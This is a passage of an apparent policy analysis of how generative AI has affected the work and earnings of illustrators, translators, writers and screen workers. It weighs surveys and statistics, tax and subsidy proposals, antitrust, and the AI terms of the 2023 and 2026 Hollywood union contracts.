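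Kim and colleagues also found that viewers bookmarked fewer of the illustrators' posts, and that both uploads and bookmarks fell further for franchises that attracted more AI pictures. Many of these artists find subscribers and commissions through the attention their posts get, so competition probably cost some of them money, although uploads don't measure income and some illustrators may have stopped posting in protest. The most exposed illustrators responded by drawing characters from more franchises. Image generators have improved since 2022, and comic artists may no longer be so well protected.

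### Payrolls and official statistics

In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (September 2026), Politano calculated that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the latest year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000.

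These figures are for industries rather than occupations. They include a film studio's accountants but leave out self-employed storyboard artists. Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing. But that pattern would also appear if audiences were moving from television to social media, which competes more directly with drama series than with concerts.

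*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) ranked American artistic occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or assist with, then compared the more and less exposed ones from 2017 to 2024 using official wage and census data. It found little sign that earnings had fallen through 2023. Some of its estimates showed weaker job growth in the more exposed occupations that year, but others did not. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) adds that working hours changed more clearly than pay, perhaps because people were experimenting with the new tools.

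This is the strongest evidence against a general collapse in artists' earnings, at least up to 2023. It is weaker evidence about illustrators, because the ranking measures exposure to language models, and an occupation threatened mainly by image generators could rank among the less exposed. Makridis also compares artists with other artists, so a loss that hit all of them equally would not show up.

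Adobe, which sells design software and AI tools, reports a more positive result in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026). It found that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. Six months is too short to tell a trend from a seasonal upswing, and job advertisements miss most freelance commissions.

### What creative workers report

Researchers can use surveys to reach freelancers whom official statistics miss and ask them why they lost a commission. The main weakness of surveys is that people who have lost work to AI have more reason to reply.

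The Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. Of these, 46 per cent had lost work because a client chose AI, and more than half had seen their income fall, according to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026). In January 2024, the Society of Authors surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received nearly 800 replies. A third of the translators and a quarter of the illustrators who replied had already lost work, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*. The two surveys reached different people, so the difference between their results does not measure how quickly conditions worsened for illustrators.

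When the Association of Photographers (AOP) surveyed its 3,000 members in January 2026, about 600 replied, and 58 per cent of those had lost commissions to AI, the same proportion as a year earlier. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* gives the average reported loss as about £34,900, up from £14,400. Yet members also reported that their incomes had risen by 10 per cent, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Perhaps different members replied each year, or perhaps photographers counted jobs they might not have got anyway. AOP's *Brave New World?* misreported the 142 per cent rise in reported losses as a 142 per cent fall in income, which is impossible.

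Creative workers tend to report losing income to AI less often than losing work to it. In Japan, about 12 per cent of creative freelancers in a survey by the Freelance League of Japan said AI had reduced their income over the past year, and 2.7 per cent had lost more than half of it, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. In a later survey of about 300 visual creators by the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association, 22 per cent reported reduced income, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. An illustrator who lost one commission to AI but replaced it with another would answer yes to the British question and no to the Japanese one.

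Novelists seem to be losing income mainly from their other work. Clementine Collett of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy surveyed 258 published British novelists between February and May 2025, nine in ten of whom had traditional publishers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39 per cent said AI had already reduced their income. Most authors can't live on novels alone, and Collett reports that the copywriting and translation work many rely on is becoming scarce, which fits the evidence from freelance platforms. Some novelists also blamed competition from AI-generated books, including books sold under their names that they hadn't written.

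American evidence points in the same direction. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists. Most were strongly opposed to using AI, and they reported fewer job opportunities and pressure from clients and bosses to use it.

The most widely publicised British figures are in *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of AI*, which five organisations published in January 2026. They were the authors', illustrators' and photographers' bodies whose surveys appear above, the Independent Society of Musicians, and the performers' union Equity. Together they represent more than 80,000 people, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, but The Stage's *On the brink* explains that it compiles data various arts organisations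 had already gathered. The photographers' part is their January 2025 survey, so citing both as separate evidence counts the same photographers twice.

### Forecasts are not losses

The most alarming numbers in this debate are often predictions. *Brave New World?*, as summarised by Valerie Vaz MP, warns that one in three creative jobs is at risk. This is a prediction by organisations that campaign for creators, not a count of jobs lost. In the Cambridge survey, 51 per cent of novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely and 85 per cent expected it to reduce their future income, but these figures measure worry. The 39 per cent who reported an actual loss are a better guide to what has happened so far.

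### Who has gained

AI has helped some people produce more. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, found that image generators made artists more productive and that other artists often rated the resulting pictures more favourably. But the average picture became less novel. A graphic designer in Bangladesh, one of 30 freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), said a logo that once took three to five days now took at most 15 minutes.

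Higher output has not meant higher pay for most creative workers. Envato, a company that sells templates, stock images and AI tools to designers, surveyed 1,033 creative workers in 2026. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports that 58 per cent used AI every day but only a quarter saw any financial benefit. The experience of the Bangladeshi freelancers helps to explain why. Ten of the 11 designers and media workers used AI, and seven of the 11 said it was replacing work. Each of them can finish a logo faster with AI, but clients know that competitors can too.

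Newcomers were the clearest winners in the image marketplaces. On the stock-image platform, the total number of active artists rose by 47 per cent even as the number working without AI fell. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5 per cent of established creators adopted AI, which led Kim and colleagues to suggest that new kinds of entrants may have benefited most. The most prolific 1 per cent of Pixiv's illustrators cut their uploads disproportionately. Any income new creators earn from AI pictures does not help the illustrators who used to sell in that market.

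Newcomers do not always have an advantage. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novice freelancers generally fell, even in fields that complement AI, where demand for experienced freelancers held up better. A beginner can upload AI pictures to a stock image site and let buyers choose, but a client hiring someone to build an AI system needs to trust that person first, and a beginner has no track record to show.

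Established creators may gain too, though the evidence is weaker. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters, found in a 2026 survey that musicians who used AI earned more than those who didn't, according to *Dream machine* (2026). This doesn't show that AI raised their earnings, since musicians who were already doing well may have been more willing to try it. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports on another survey in which AI use was higher among creative workers who could "afford to take the risk".

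### What else could explain the losses

Creative work faced several other pressures when generative AI arrived. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and continued until July 2023. Start-ups that had relied on cheap funding had to cut spending, and many presumably ordered fewer blog posts and logos. Advertising budgets, which illustrators, copywriters and photographers all depend on, also rise and fall with the economy.

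Film and television had their own problems. Streaming companies commissioned huge numbers of programmes while competing for subscribers, then cut back. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 halted much of the remaining production for months. Politano also mentions mergers, production moving abroad and viewers switching to social media. Any of these could put an American film crew out of work even if studios didn't use AI.

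People who lose commissions often can't tell why. An illustrator interviewed for Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* described smaller budgets, agencies that had lost contracts and publications that had closed. She might have lost those commissions even without AI, or some of the agencies might have lost contracts because their clients had turned to AI. Politano points out that media firms keep quiet about their use of AI, partly to avoid a public backlash and partly because it could weaken their copyrights. Surveys can therefore miss losses to AI and also attribute other losses to it.

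The comparison studies solve part of this problem. If a rise in interest rates reduced all freelance work by the same proportion, its effect would cancel out. But writing may have depended more on start-ups or marketing budgets than the comparison jobs did, so the Upwork estimates could still be somewhat too high. The stock-image study's results are harder to attribute to the economy. An advertising slump might have hurt sales of tennis-ball pictures more than sales of Starbucks-cup pictures, but total sales of tennis-ball pictures rose.

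### Which occupations have lost work

Losses are clearest among translators and writers of routine commercial text. Several studies with comparison groups found declines in earnings or demand, and the newest Upwork data suggest that content writing was still declining in 2026. The size of the losses is less certain, with estimates ranging from a few per cent of earnings to as much as half of demand.

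The evidence is also strong for stock image sellers and online illustrators. It is weaker for commissioned illustration and photography, where the 46 and 58 per cent figures come from people who chose to answer their own associations' surveys. Many of those reports are still likely to be accurate, given the findings of the marketplace studies.

The results for design jobs are mixed. Job posts for image creation fell after the first image generators came out. Graphic design held nearly the same share of Upwork posts in 2026 as in 2025, but web and mobile design lost about an eighth of its share. Video and animation gained share, but this does not prove that animators are safe, because video generators became useful later than text and image generators.

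Novelists report losses mainly in the copywriting and translation work that supports their books, so protecting only novels would miss much of the damage. Film and television workers have lost a great many jobs, but nobody has shown how many of those losses AI caused. For actors and musicians, the evidence is mostly surveys and industry totals, which cannot separate the effect of AI from the decline in production.

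## Taxes, public spending and competition policy

The economists want governments to steer AI because they think markets produce too many tools that replace people and too few that help them. If markets already produced the right mix, a policy that changed it would make the country poorer. The case therefore depends on finding a market failure, a reason why companies seeking profit leave society as a whole worse off.

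### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues blame both the firms that buy AI and the firms that develop it. Their main argument about buyers concerns "rents", the extra pay some workers get above what they could earn elsewhere. The writers of a hit television series may earn rents because the studio can't easily make the show without them. If the studio replaced them with software, it could keep that extra pay, so it might buy the software even if software was a wasteful way to write scripts.

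Suppose a studio pays a writer $90,000 a year, and the best job she could find elsewhere pays $60,000. Software that does her work equally well costs $75,000 a year to run. The studio saves $15,000 a year by replacing her, but she loses $30,000. Together they are $15,000 worse off, because running the software uses $75,000 worth of chips, electricity and engineers' time to free a worker whose time is worth $60,000 elsewhere.

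Managers may also automate to weaken a union. The paper expects firms in conflict with their unions to avoid pro-worker AI because it would make workers harder to replace.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2026) provides the best evidence for the argument about rents. It covers 500 demographic groups and 49 industries in the United States from 1980 to 2016 (Dizikes, 2026, *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*). Firms tended to automate the work of people who earned more than similar workers. This offset an estimated 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains that automation would otherwise have brought.

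The data end before generative AI, and the workers who lost their premium were often people without degrees. The argument probably extends to unionised screenwriters and to staff artists at successful game studios. It fits freelance illustrators less well. An illustrator who competes with thousands of others is unlikely to earn much of a premium, so a client who replaces her is mostly buying something cheaper. This market failure doesn't explain her loss of income.

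The argument about developers has less evidence behind it. Leading AI companies already know how to build automation software and sell it to businesses, and a tool that made workers more valuable could reduce those sales. Start-ups have similar incentives because they often build on the big companies' platforms and hope to sell their technology to those companies. The paper also blames the pursuit of AGI, which influences what researchers work on and what funders support. But it accepts that the market might correct itself in the long run if pro-worker tools were a missed opportunity for profit. Its claim that firms are not adopting such tools rests on what it calls an "informal assessment".

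### Is there an unpriced harm?

Gans, who also objected to the paper's definition of pro-worker technology, wants the paper to identify something the market fails to price. Economists could justify action on fossil fuels because nobody was paying for the pollution. He sees no equally clear reason for the paper's nine policies, which he considers a list of things its authors wanted anyway.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) that officials know too little to pick winning technologies or foresee their effects. Cash machines, for example, seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets likewise led to new careers in financial analysis.

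The study of rents is the best available answer to the question about pricing. In the invented example, the studio counts the writer's whole $90,000 as a cost, but $30,000 of it is only a transfer from the studio to her. Replacing her therefore looks more efficient to the studio than it is. This is the kind of specific failure Gans asks for, though it would justify only policies that make such replacements less attractive.

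A developer that trains an image generator on scraped illustrations gets an important input for free. Illustrators will make fewer pictures if they can't earn a living from them, and developers will eventually have less new work to train on. This is a problem even though economists could argue that a price of zero is efficient for finished pictures, since copying them uses nothing up.

In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Acemoglu (2023) conceded that it was hard to target the direction of AI in the abstract. The 2026 paper proposes that the government set goals for services it already pays for and let developers compete to meet them. This requires less foresight than choosing a technology, but someone still has to decide whether a tool has helped workers or made them easier to replace.

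AEI's example of cash machines is less reassuring for creative workers than for bank tellers. A growing market protects the people already working in it only if the extra customers still need them. AI also expanded the stock-image market, but artists who didn't use it lost out.

### What equal taxes would change

Officials could equalise taxes on labour and on software and equipment without having to predict anything. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The lower figure is mostly payroll and income tax, and the higher one also counts the benefits people lose when they find work. The tax on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half the decline came from rules that let companies deduct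 the cost of their purchases sooner.

The gap between taxes on labour and capital matters most when a machine and a worker cost almost the same, because automation then saves a company very little but still puts someone out of work. In the study's model, the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, and adopting them would raise employment by 4 per cent.

Congress has since moved in the opposite direction. The 2017 reform temporarily let companies deduct the full cost of software and equipment immediately. By 2025 they could deduct only 40 per cent immediately, but a law passed that year permanently restored the full deduction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the change lowered the effective tax rate on corporate investment in packaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 per cent, and on equipment from 10.8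 to 3.3 per cent. These estimates use a different method from the 2020 study's, so the two sets don't form a single series.

Consider a games company that can either employ an artist for $50,000 a year or buy software that does the same work. Suppose it pays a 25 per cent tax on her salary and a 5 per cent tax on the price of the software:

Artist: 50,000 × 1.25 = $62,500

Software: 59,500 × 1.05 = $62,475

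The company saves money by buying the software if it costs less than about $59,500. If both taxes were 25 per cent, the software would be cheaper only below $50,000. Equal taxes would therefore save the artist's job if the software cost between $50,000 and $59,500.

If the software costs $2,000, the reform raises its price with tax from $2,100 to $2,500. The artist still costs $62,500, so the software is far cheaper either way. Subscriptions to image generators are much closer to this case than to the first.

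Even the first case overstates the reform's effect, because the actual tax falls on the return from owning software, not on its price. Packaged software loses its value quickly, so most of the cost of using it comes from replacing it. The Congressional Research Service estimates that when the 2025 law cut the tax rate from 20.2 to 1.8 per cent, the annual cost of using such software fell by only 1.7 per cent. On the same figures, raising the rate to 25 per cent would add a little over 2 per cent to the cost. That would save the artist's job only if the software cost the company between roughly $61,100 and $62,500 a year.

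Clients of many freelancers pay no more tax for hiring them than they would for using AI. A magazine that hires a freelance illustrator in the United States pays no payroll tax on her fee and can deduct the whole fee, just as it would deduct a subscription to an image generator. The illustrator pays the equivalent of payroll tax herself. Cutting that tax would let her keep more of each fee or charge a little less, but her price would still be far higher than a generator's.

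### Does the tax gap exist?

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favours higher taxes on large corporations, thinks the American tax system favours machines over workers. ITEP (2026) compares a company that spends $500,000 on a machine and deducts it immediately with one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years and deducts her wages over those ten years. Some economists deny that the system favours machines. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, regards immediate deduction as equal treatment, since companies also deduct wages in full in the year they pay them.

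Michel is right that both companies in ITEP's comparison deduct the money when they spend it. The remaining difference is mainly the payroll tax, which Michel thinks workers bear through lower take-home pay. If so, cutting that tax would raise employed artists' take-home pay but do little to protect their jobs.

The 2020 study was published with comments from two other economists, who raised different problems. Eric Zwick argued that faster deductions change only when a company pays tax, so they are worth little when interest rates are low. They are worth more now that rates have risen. Zwick also cited evidence that firms that bought more equipment because of these deductions had larger wage bills, and that employment in the affected areas stayed the same or rose. This evidence fits poorly with the theory, although it concerns equipment bought before generative AI.

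Lawrence Katz raised a problem that matters more for creative work. Tax authorities can tell software from buildings, but they would struggle to tell software that displaces workers from software that helps them. A higher tax on software would fall on an illustrator's drawing program as well as on the image generator that competes with her. Katz also warned that taxing automation could eliminate jobs in industries facing foreign competition. Animation is an example, since a studio that can't match a foreign rival's prices may lose the contract.

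A more direct approach is to tax computing power, which Michel quotes Simon Johnson as calling a sensible option for slowing automation. The tax would raise the cost of running an image generator, whoever owned it. But if a picture costs five cents to generate, even a 100 per cent tax would only raise that to ten cents, and few clients would go back to an illustrator because of the extra five cents.

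City Journal's *“Pro-Worker AI” Means Deregulation* proposes making people cheaper to employ instead of making machines more expensive. Its example is a New York paralegal earning $80,000, whose mandatory benefits, insurance and payroll taxes add roughly 40 per cent to her employer's costs. It recommends reducing the influence of unions and making benefits such as paid sick leave optional. Freelance creative work is a fair test of this idea, because freelancers already go without most of these benefits, yet their clients still cut back on writing and translation.

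### Public money in schools, hospitals and culture

Governments have more influence over AI in sectors where they are major buyers, because they can tell suppliers what they want. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues begin with health care and education. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of it. Public money also covers 92 per cent of spending on primary and secondary schools.

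The paper's main precedent is a 2009 law that rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. The share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This suggests that public money can spread a technology quickly, but choosing one that makes workers' skills more valuable is harder, so the paper calls for AI expertise in government.

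Some creative workers could lose from this programme even if it succeeds. Schools are major buyers of commissioned writing and illustration, mostly through textbooks. A tool that helped teachers write and illustrate their own worksheets might be pro-worker for the teachers while taking commissions away from textbook illustrators. A school authority could prevent this by requiring publishers to use human illustrators, but the protection would come at the expense of its own budget.

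In the United States, no public body funds as large a share of culture as government does of schooling. The closest equivalents are public broadcasters, arts councils, film subsidies, and the museums and government departments that commission exhibitions, leaflets and translations. These matter more in Europe, where several countries fund large public broadcasters.

American film and television companies get generous tax breaks. The 2025 law also restored the immediate deduction of their production costs. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this cut the effective tax rate on corporate investment in cinema films from 11.9 to 1.8 per cent, and in television programmes from 14.7 to 1.8 per cent. Investment in books, music and similar works got no such help and still faces a rate of about 21 per cent. The estimates are broken down by type of asset and do not distinguish films by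 how many people they employ.

A government could attach conditions to this kind of support. Many countries and American states also offer film tax credits, which repay part of what a producer spends locally. Suppose a producer can pay animators $200,000 or get the same scenes from an AI system for $150,000. A 30 per cent credit on all spending reduces these costs to $140,000 and $105,000, so AI remains cheaper. If the credit covers only wages, the animators cost $140,000 and the AI system $150,000, so the producer has a reason to hire people.

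A 30 per cent credit limited to wages protects animators' jobs only while AI costs more than 70 per cent as much as they do. If the AI system costs $20,000, the credit wouldn't protect their jobs. A stricter rule could withdraw the credit from the whole film unless people do the animation. On a $2 million film with a 30 per cent credit, a producer who broke the rule to save $180,000 would lose about $600,000. Of the measures in this group, this rule creates the strongest incentive to keep creative workers, because the producer risks the subsidy on the entire budget.

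Such a rule would need a workable definition of animation by people. An animator who uses AI to fill in the frames between two drawings is still animating, but a producer could also hire one person to generate the whole film with AI and call her an animator. Funders could require a minimum number of staff or a minimum amount of spending on wages, and check either against contracts and payrolls. They would then be paying for jobs whether or not the film needed them. A public broadcaster with a fixed budget might also have to commission fewer programmes, and the writers and actors on the programmes it dropped would lose work.

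The larger weakness is that conditions on public money would not help most commercial freelancers. The clearest losses so far are in translation, routine commercial writing and stock images. Arts councils don't fund product descriptions, and a company that wants a picture for its website has no subsidy to lose. The conditions could protect some screenwriters, animators, actors and literary translators, and would pass the displacement test for those people.

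### Grants and prizes for better tools

The economists also want public money to fund research into tools that work well with people. The US government invested nearly $3 billion a year in AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, which they consider enough to make a difference. Private investment is far larger. Michel cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending for the following year, of which $3 billion is about 0.2%. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because much of the private money goes on chips and data centres, and a specialised tool can run on a model that somebody else has already paid to train.

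A funder that wanted to help creative workers should first ask which tasks they would like to hand over to AI. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), American workers in many occupations rated 844 tasks on a five-point scale of how much they wanted AI to automate them. Only 17.1 per cent of tasks in arts, design and media scored above the midpoint. Many software developers would presumably start by automating drawing or writing, because customers pay for that work, but creative workers might prefer help with invoices, rights paperwork or searching through old files.

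A tool could also extend expertise without taking over the valued part of the work. A literary translator on the fifth novel in a series could use one that finds every earlier passage where a character uses a nickname, shows how she translated it each time, and warns her when a new version would spoil a pun two books later. She would still choose the words, and the tool would be little use to someone who couldn't translate, so it would be less likely than a general translation program to bring in cheaper competitors.

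The 2026 paper suggests prize competitions, like those run by the American defence research agency DARPA, to avoid picking a winner in advance. The government sets a goal, several teams try to reach it, and the government pays for results. This partly answers AEI's objection, because officials would not have to know beforehand which design will work. But according to the paper, American politics probably could not tolerate the failure of many publicly funded firms.

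The goal of such a prize would determine whether it helped translators. If it went to the tool that produced the most acceptable pages per hour, the winner might be a program that needed hardly any translators. A better contest would give each tool to a group of working translators for a year and compare their earnings with those of a similar group without it. Even then, any gain might not last, because publishers could cut the rate per page once every translator had the tool. Clients could also still choose to replace workers, even where grants and prizes had produced an alternative.

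### Would more competition change the tools?

The case for antitrust enforcement is that if a few dominant companies profit mainly from automation and advertising, start-ups will build things those companies want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues propose stricter scrutiny of mergers and action against predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out competitors). They expect this to make room for companies with other business models, some of which might sell tools that make workers more valuable. AEI also wants government to keep markets competitive, so antitrust enforcement is one of the few proposals both sides accept in principle.

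Image generation gives little reason to expect that more competition would protect illustrators. Midjourney and NovelAI, two of the generators that did most to unsettle illustrators, came from small independent companies entering a new market with many competitors. These companies sold finished pictures because many customers wanted them, and less concentration would not have changed that demand.

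In December 2023, Adobe abandoned its $20 billion purchase of Figma, whose software many designers use to plan websites and apps, after European and British regulators objected. Designers kept a choice of suppliers, which probably helps restrain prices. But Figma still moved into automation as an independent company, and in 2025 it released a tool that turns a written description into a working prototype. This is only one case, and nobody knows what Figma would have built under Adobe, so it can't settle whether merger control slows automation.

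Competition could speed up displacement, since rival developers tend to cut prices and cheaper generators attract more clients. If developers were selling below cost, action against predatory pricing would slow displacement by forcing them to charge more. Acemoglu told the Senate that a competitive AI market would not be a panacea, though it would at least stop a few companies from monopolising the tools and the data.

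Antitrust enforcement has a better record of protecting creative pay when it targets the companies that buy creative work. In 2022, a federal judge blocked Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster, largely because the merger threatened to reduce advances for authors expected to write bestsellers. An author with several possible publishers can also refuse one whose contract allows it to replace her translator or illustrator with AI. Blocking such mergers helps authors whom publishers compete for, but does much less for a copywriter whose client no longer needs one. Antitrust law can also hurt freelancers by preventing them from bargaining together.

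### Who pays for the training data?

None of these measures, as the 2026 paper proposes them, would require developers to ask creative workers for permission or pay them. A tax on software would be the same whether the developer had licensed its training images or scraped them, and the revenue would go to the Treasury. A research team could win a public prize for a translation tool trained on translated novels without the translators' knowledge.

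Public funders could add such a requirement themselves. An arts council that gives grants for creative tools could require that the tools be trained only on work creators had agreed to supply, and a broadcaster could refuse AI-generated footage from a system trained without permission. Both would need a way to check, but few developers publish a full list of the works in their training data.

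## Union contracts and bargaining rights

Taxes and subsidies change what an employer pays to replace workers, but the employer still decides alone whether to replace them. One of the nine directions in the economists' 2026 paper is to give workers a voice in that decision. Hollywood is the best test of what this can achieve, because its unions have negotiated over AI twice, in 2023 and 2026.

### What "worker voice" means

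Proposed bargaining rights over AI vary widely in strength. The British think tank IPPR wants a law requiring employers to disclose their use of AI to staff and to consult or even negotiate with them about new systems. It also wants workers on company boards. In the United States, Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that workers' voice depends on minimum legal standards and collective bargaining, which together push employers towards AI that complements people's skills.

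Suppose a publisher plans to generate its book covers with AI. If it only has to disclose the plan, its staff designers find out about it, which may give them time to look for other jobs. If it has to consult them, they can object, but the publisher can still go ahead. If it has to negotiate, they can ask for terms and go on strike if they don't get them. A seat on the board gives them a vote on the plan, though usually a minority one.

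American employers must already bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions. They often argue that this duty covers a new technology's effects on staff but not the decision to adopt it. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI.

### What screenwriters won in 2023

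The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates one contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement, with an alliance of studios and streaming companies. The agreement sets minimum terms at every company that signs it. Before the 2023 strike, writers worried that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

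The contract that ended the strike dealt with this fear directly. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, lists the main terms:

- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material" under the contract.
- Unpublished AI-generated text does not count as source material when the Guild and the studios work out a writer's pay and credit.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI or includes AI-generated text.
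- A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.

The rule on source material provides most of the protection. Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a new screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, a studio could generate a draft for a few dollars, give it to a writer and pay her $40,000. Under the rule, she counts as the first writer, so the studio owes her $100,000. The studio may still generate the draft, but doing so doesn't reduce her fee. Equal taxes on labour and software would have only slightly reduced the $60,000 saving that was possible without the rule.

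The rule helps only if the studio hires a writer. None of the listed terms stops a studio from filming a script that AI wrote alone. Studios have another reason to avoid this, since American copyright protects only what a human author has created, so rivals could copy the AI-written parts.

Staffing minimums protect jobs more directly. The 2023 contract set a minimum size for many television writers' rooms and required some series to keep writers on during production. According to the WGA, the production rule calls for two writers besides the showrunner (the head writer), and the 2026 contract extends it to more series on pay television and streaming. These minimums apply no matter how good AI gets. They don't help writers whose series aren't commissioned, and American film and television have lost nearly a third of their jobs in four years.

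John August, a member of the Guild's negotiating committee, said before the 2026 talks that the protections had held up and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. August was about to ask the studios for more, so he had an incentive to report any violations. But for most of the three years before the talks, AI was a much weaker screenwriter than it is now, so the protections have not yet been tested under the hardest conditions.

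### The question of training

The Guild also demanded in 2023 that material covered by its contract "can't be used to train AI", according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The studios did not agree to this, but the Guild reserved the right to argue that training on writers' material breaks the contract or the law.

In 2026 the Guild asked for money instead of a ban. August accepted that the studios own the copyrights in the scripts but compared a training licence to a repeat broadcast. Writers get payments called residuals when a studio reuses their work, and August argued that a studio earning money by licensing scripts to an AI developer should share it in the same way. "We are owed money", August told the Los Angeles Times (2026). Members were behind the negotiators, with 97 per cent support, according to No Film School's *What's At Stake in the WGA and SAG-AFTRA 2026 Negotiations?*

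A residual can be small. Under some foreign television licences, writers get 1.2 per cent of the revenue. If a studio licensed 1,000 scripts for $10 million, writers would share $120,000 at that rate, or $120 a script. The Guild wanted to establish the principle first, an aim August described as staking a claim.

### What the 2026 contract says about training

In the agreement published by the WGA (2026), the studios agreed that a company must notify the Guild in writing when it makes a deal that meets every condition in the table. "GAI" stands for generative artificial intelligence.

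| Words of the contract | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| The company "grants a license to a non-affiliated third party" | Training by the studio itself or by a company in the same group, and scraping that nobody licensed |
| The licence "provides for compensation to be paid to the Company" | A licence the studio gives away |
| It is for "the use of literary material covered by this Agreement" | Scripts written outside the contract |
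| The use is "to train a public-facing commercially available GAI system" | A private model built for the studio |
| The training is "for the purpose of creating new outputs" | A tool that only sorts or searches scripts |

If the Guild asks, the company must then meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", subject to appropriate confidentiality agreements. The company has no further duty and does not need consent from the Guild or the writers. The words "if any" allow for a licence that pays writers nothing. The clause sets no deadline for the notice, so the Guild could learn of a licence after the company has signed it.

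The gap for private models could matter a great deal, because a model that helps a studio develop its own films is more likely to reduce the studio's demand for writers than a public chatbot trained on its scripts. In 2024, the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film and television library for the studio's own use. A similar deal today would probably not trigger the clause, because the public could not use the model.

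The Guild's guide for members describes the clause more broadly than the contract words it. The guide includes licences for the films and programmes made from scripts, but the contract mentions only literary material. The guide also describes the notice as including any payment to writers, which the contract leaves to the discussion. If a studio licensed its finished films but not the screenplays, the studio and the Guild might disagree about whether notice was required.

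Notice still has some value because the Guild can learn from it which studios are selling scripts and to whom. That would help the Guild decide how much to demand in future or whether to challenge a licence in arbitration. The contract also entitles the Guild to meetings at least twice a year about each company's current and planned use of AI.

The rest of the deal suggests why the writers settled for so little on training. Their health fund was in trouble, and to get what it called historically high contributions, the Guild accepted a four-year contract, running until 1 May 2030, instead of the usual three. It expects an extra $321 million for the fund, $280 million of it new money from the companies. A screenwriter with a sick child may sensibly prefer secure health insurance to a share of the income from training licences that her studio might never sell. But a union's demands compete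 with one another, and this time payment for training got less priority than health insurance.

### Actors, directors and animators

Studios can copy an actor's face and voice as well as a performance. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won its first rules on "digital replicas" in film and television in 2023. A digital replica is a computer-generated version of a real performer, made either with the performer's help during a job or from existing recordings. The rules generally require the performer's consent and a reasonably specific description of how the producer will use the replica.

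The rules also protect actors' pay. If an actor works for ten days and the studio uses her replica in scenes that would have taken another five, it owes her fifteen days' pay, though the producer estimates the extra days. The rule gives nothing to the make-up artists, drivers and camera crew who would have worked on those five days.

SAG-AFTRA (2026) reports that 91.42 per cent of the ballots returned by 4 June favoured a new four-year contract. The contract revises the rules on consent and payment, restricts replicas of children, and governs how companies secure and transfer replica files, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a summary by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers.

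The contract also covers synthetic performers, which are invented characters that look human but do not copy a particular actor. A producer who wants to use one in a role that a person would otherwise have played must bargain with the union. This comes closer to addressing displacement than the replica rules do, since there is no particular actor whose consent the producer needs. But the union cannot veto the use, and actors who were never cast won't know which parts they lost.

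Training is much less prominent in the actors' contract than in the writers'. Jackson Lewis describes SAG-AFTRA as focusing on likeness, voice and synthetic performances, and the writers as focusing on training and disclosure. A developer could use thousands of recorded performances to teach a model how people move and speak without making a replica of any one actor, and requiring consent for replicas would then offer little protection.

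The directors' 2026 contract combines several of these approaches. It confirms directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage and requires companies to be open about their use of generative AI and about licensing directors' work to train commercial systems. Employers will also pay for a programme to help directors learn new skills. Jackson Lewis mentions no payment for the AI training licences. Authority over footage helps working directors more than those looking for work.

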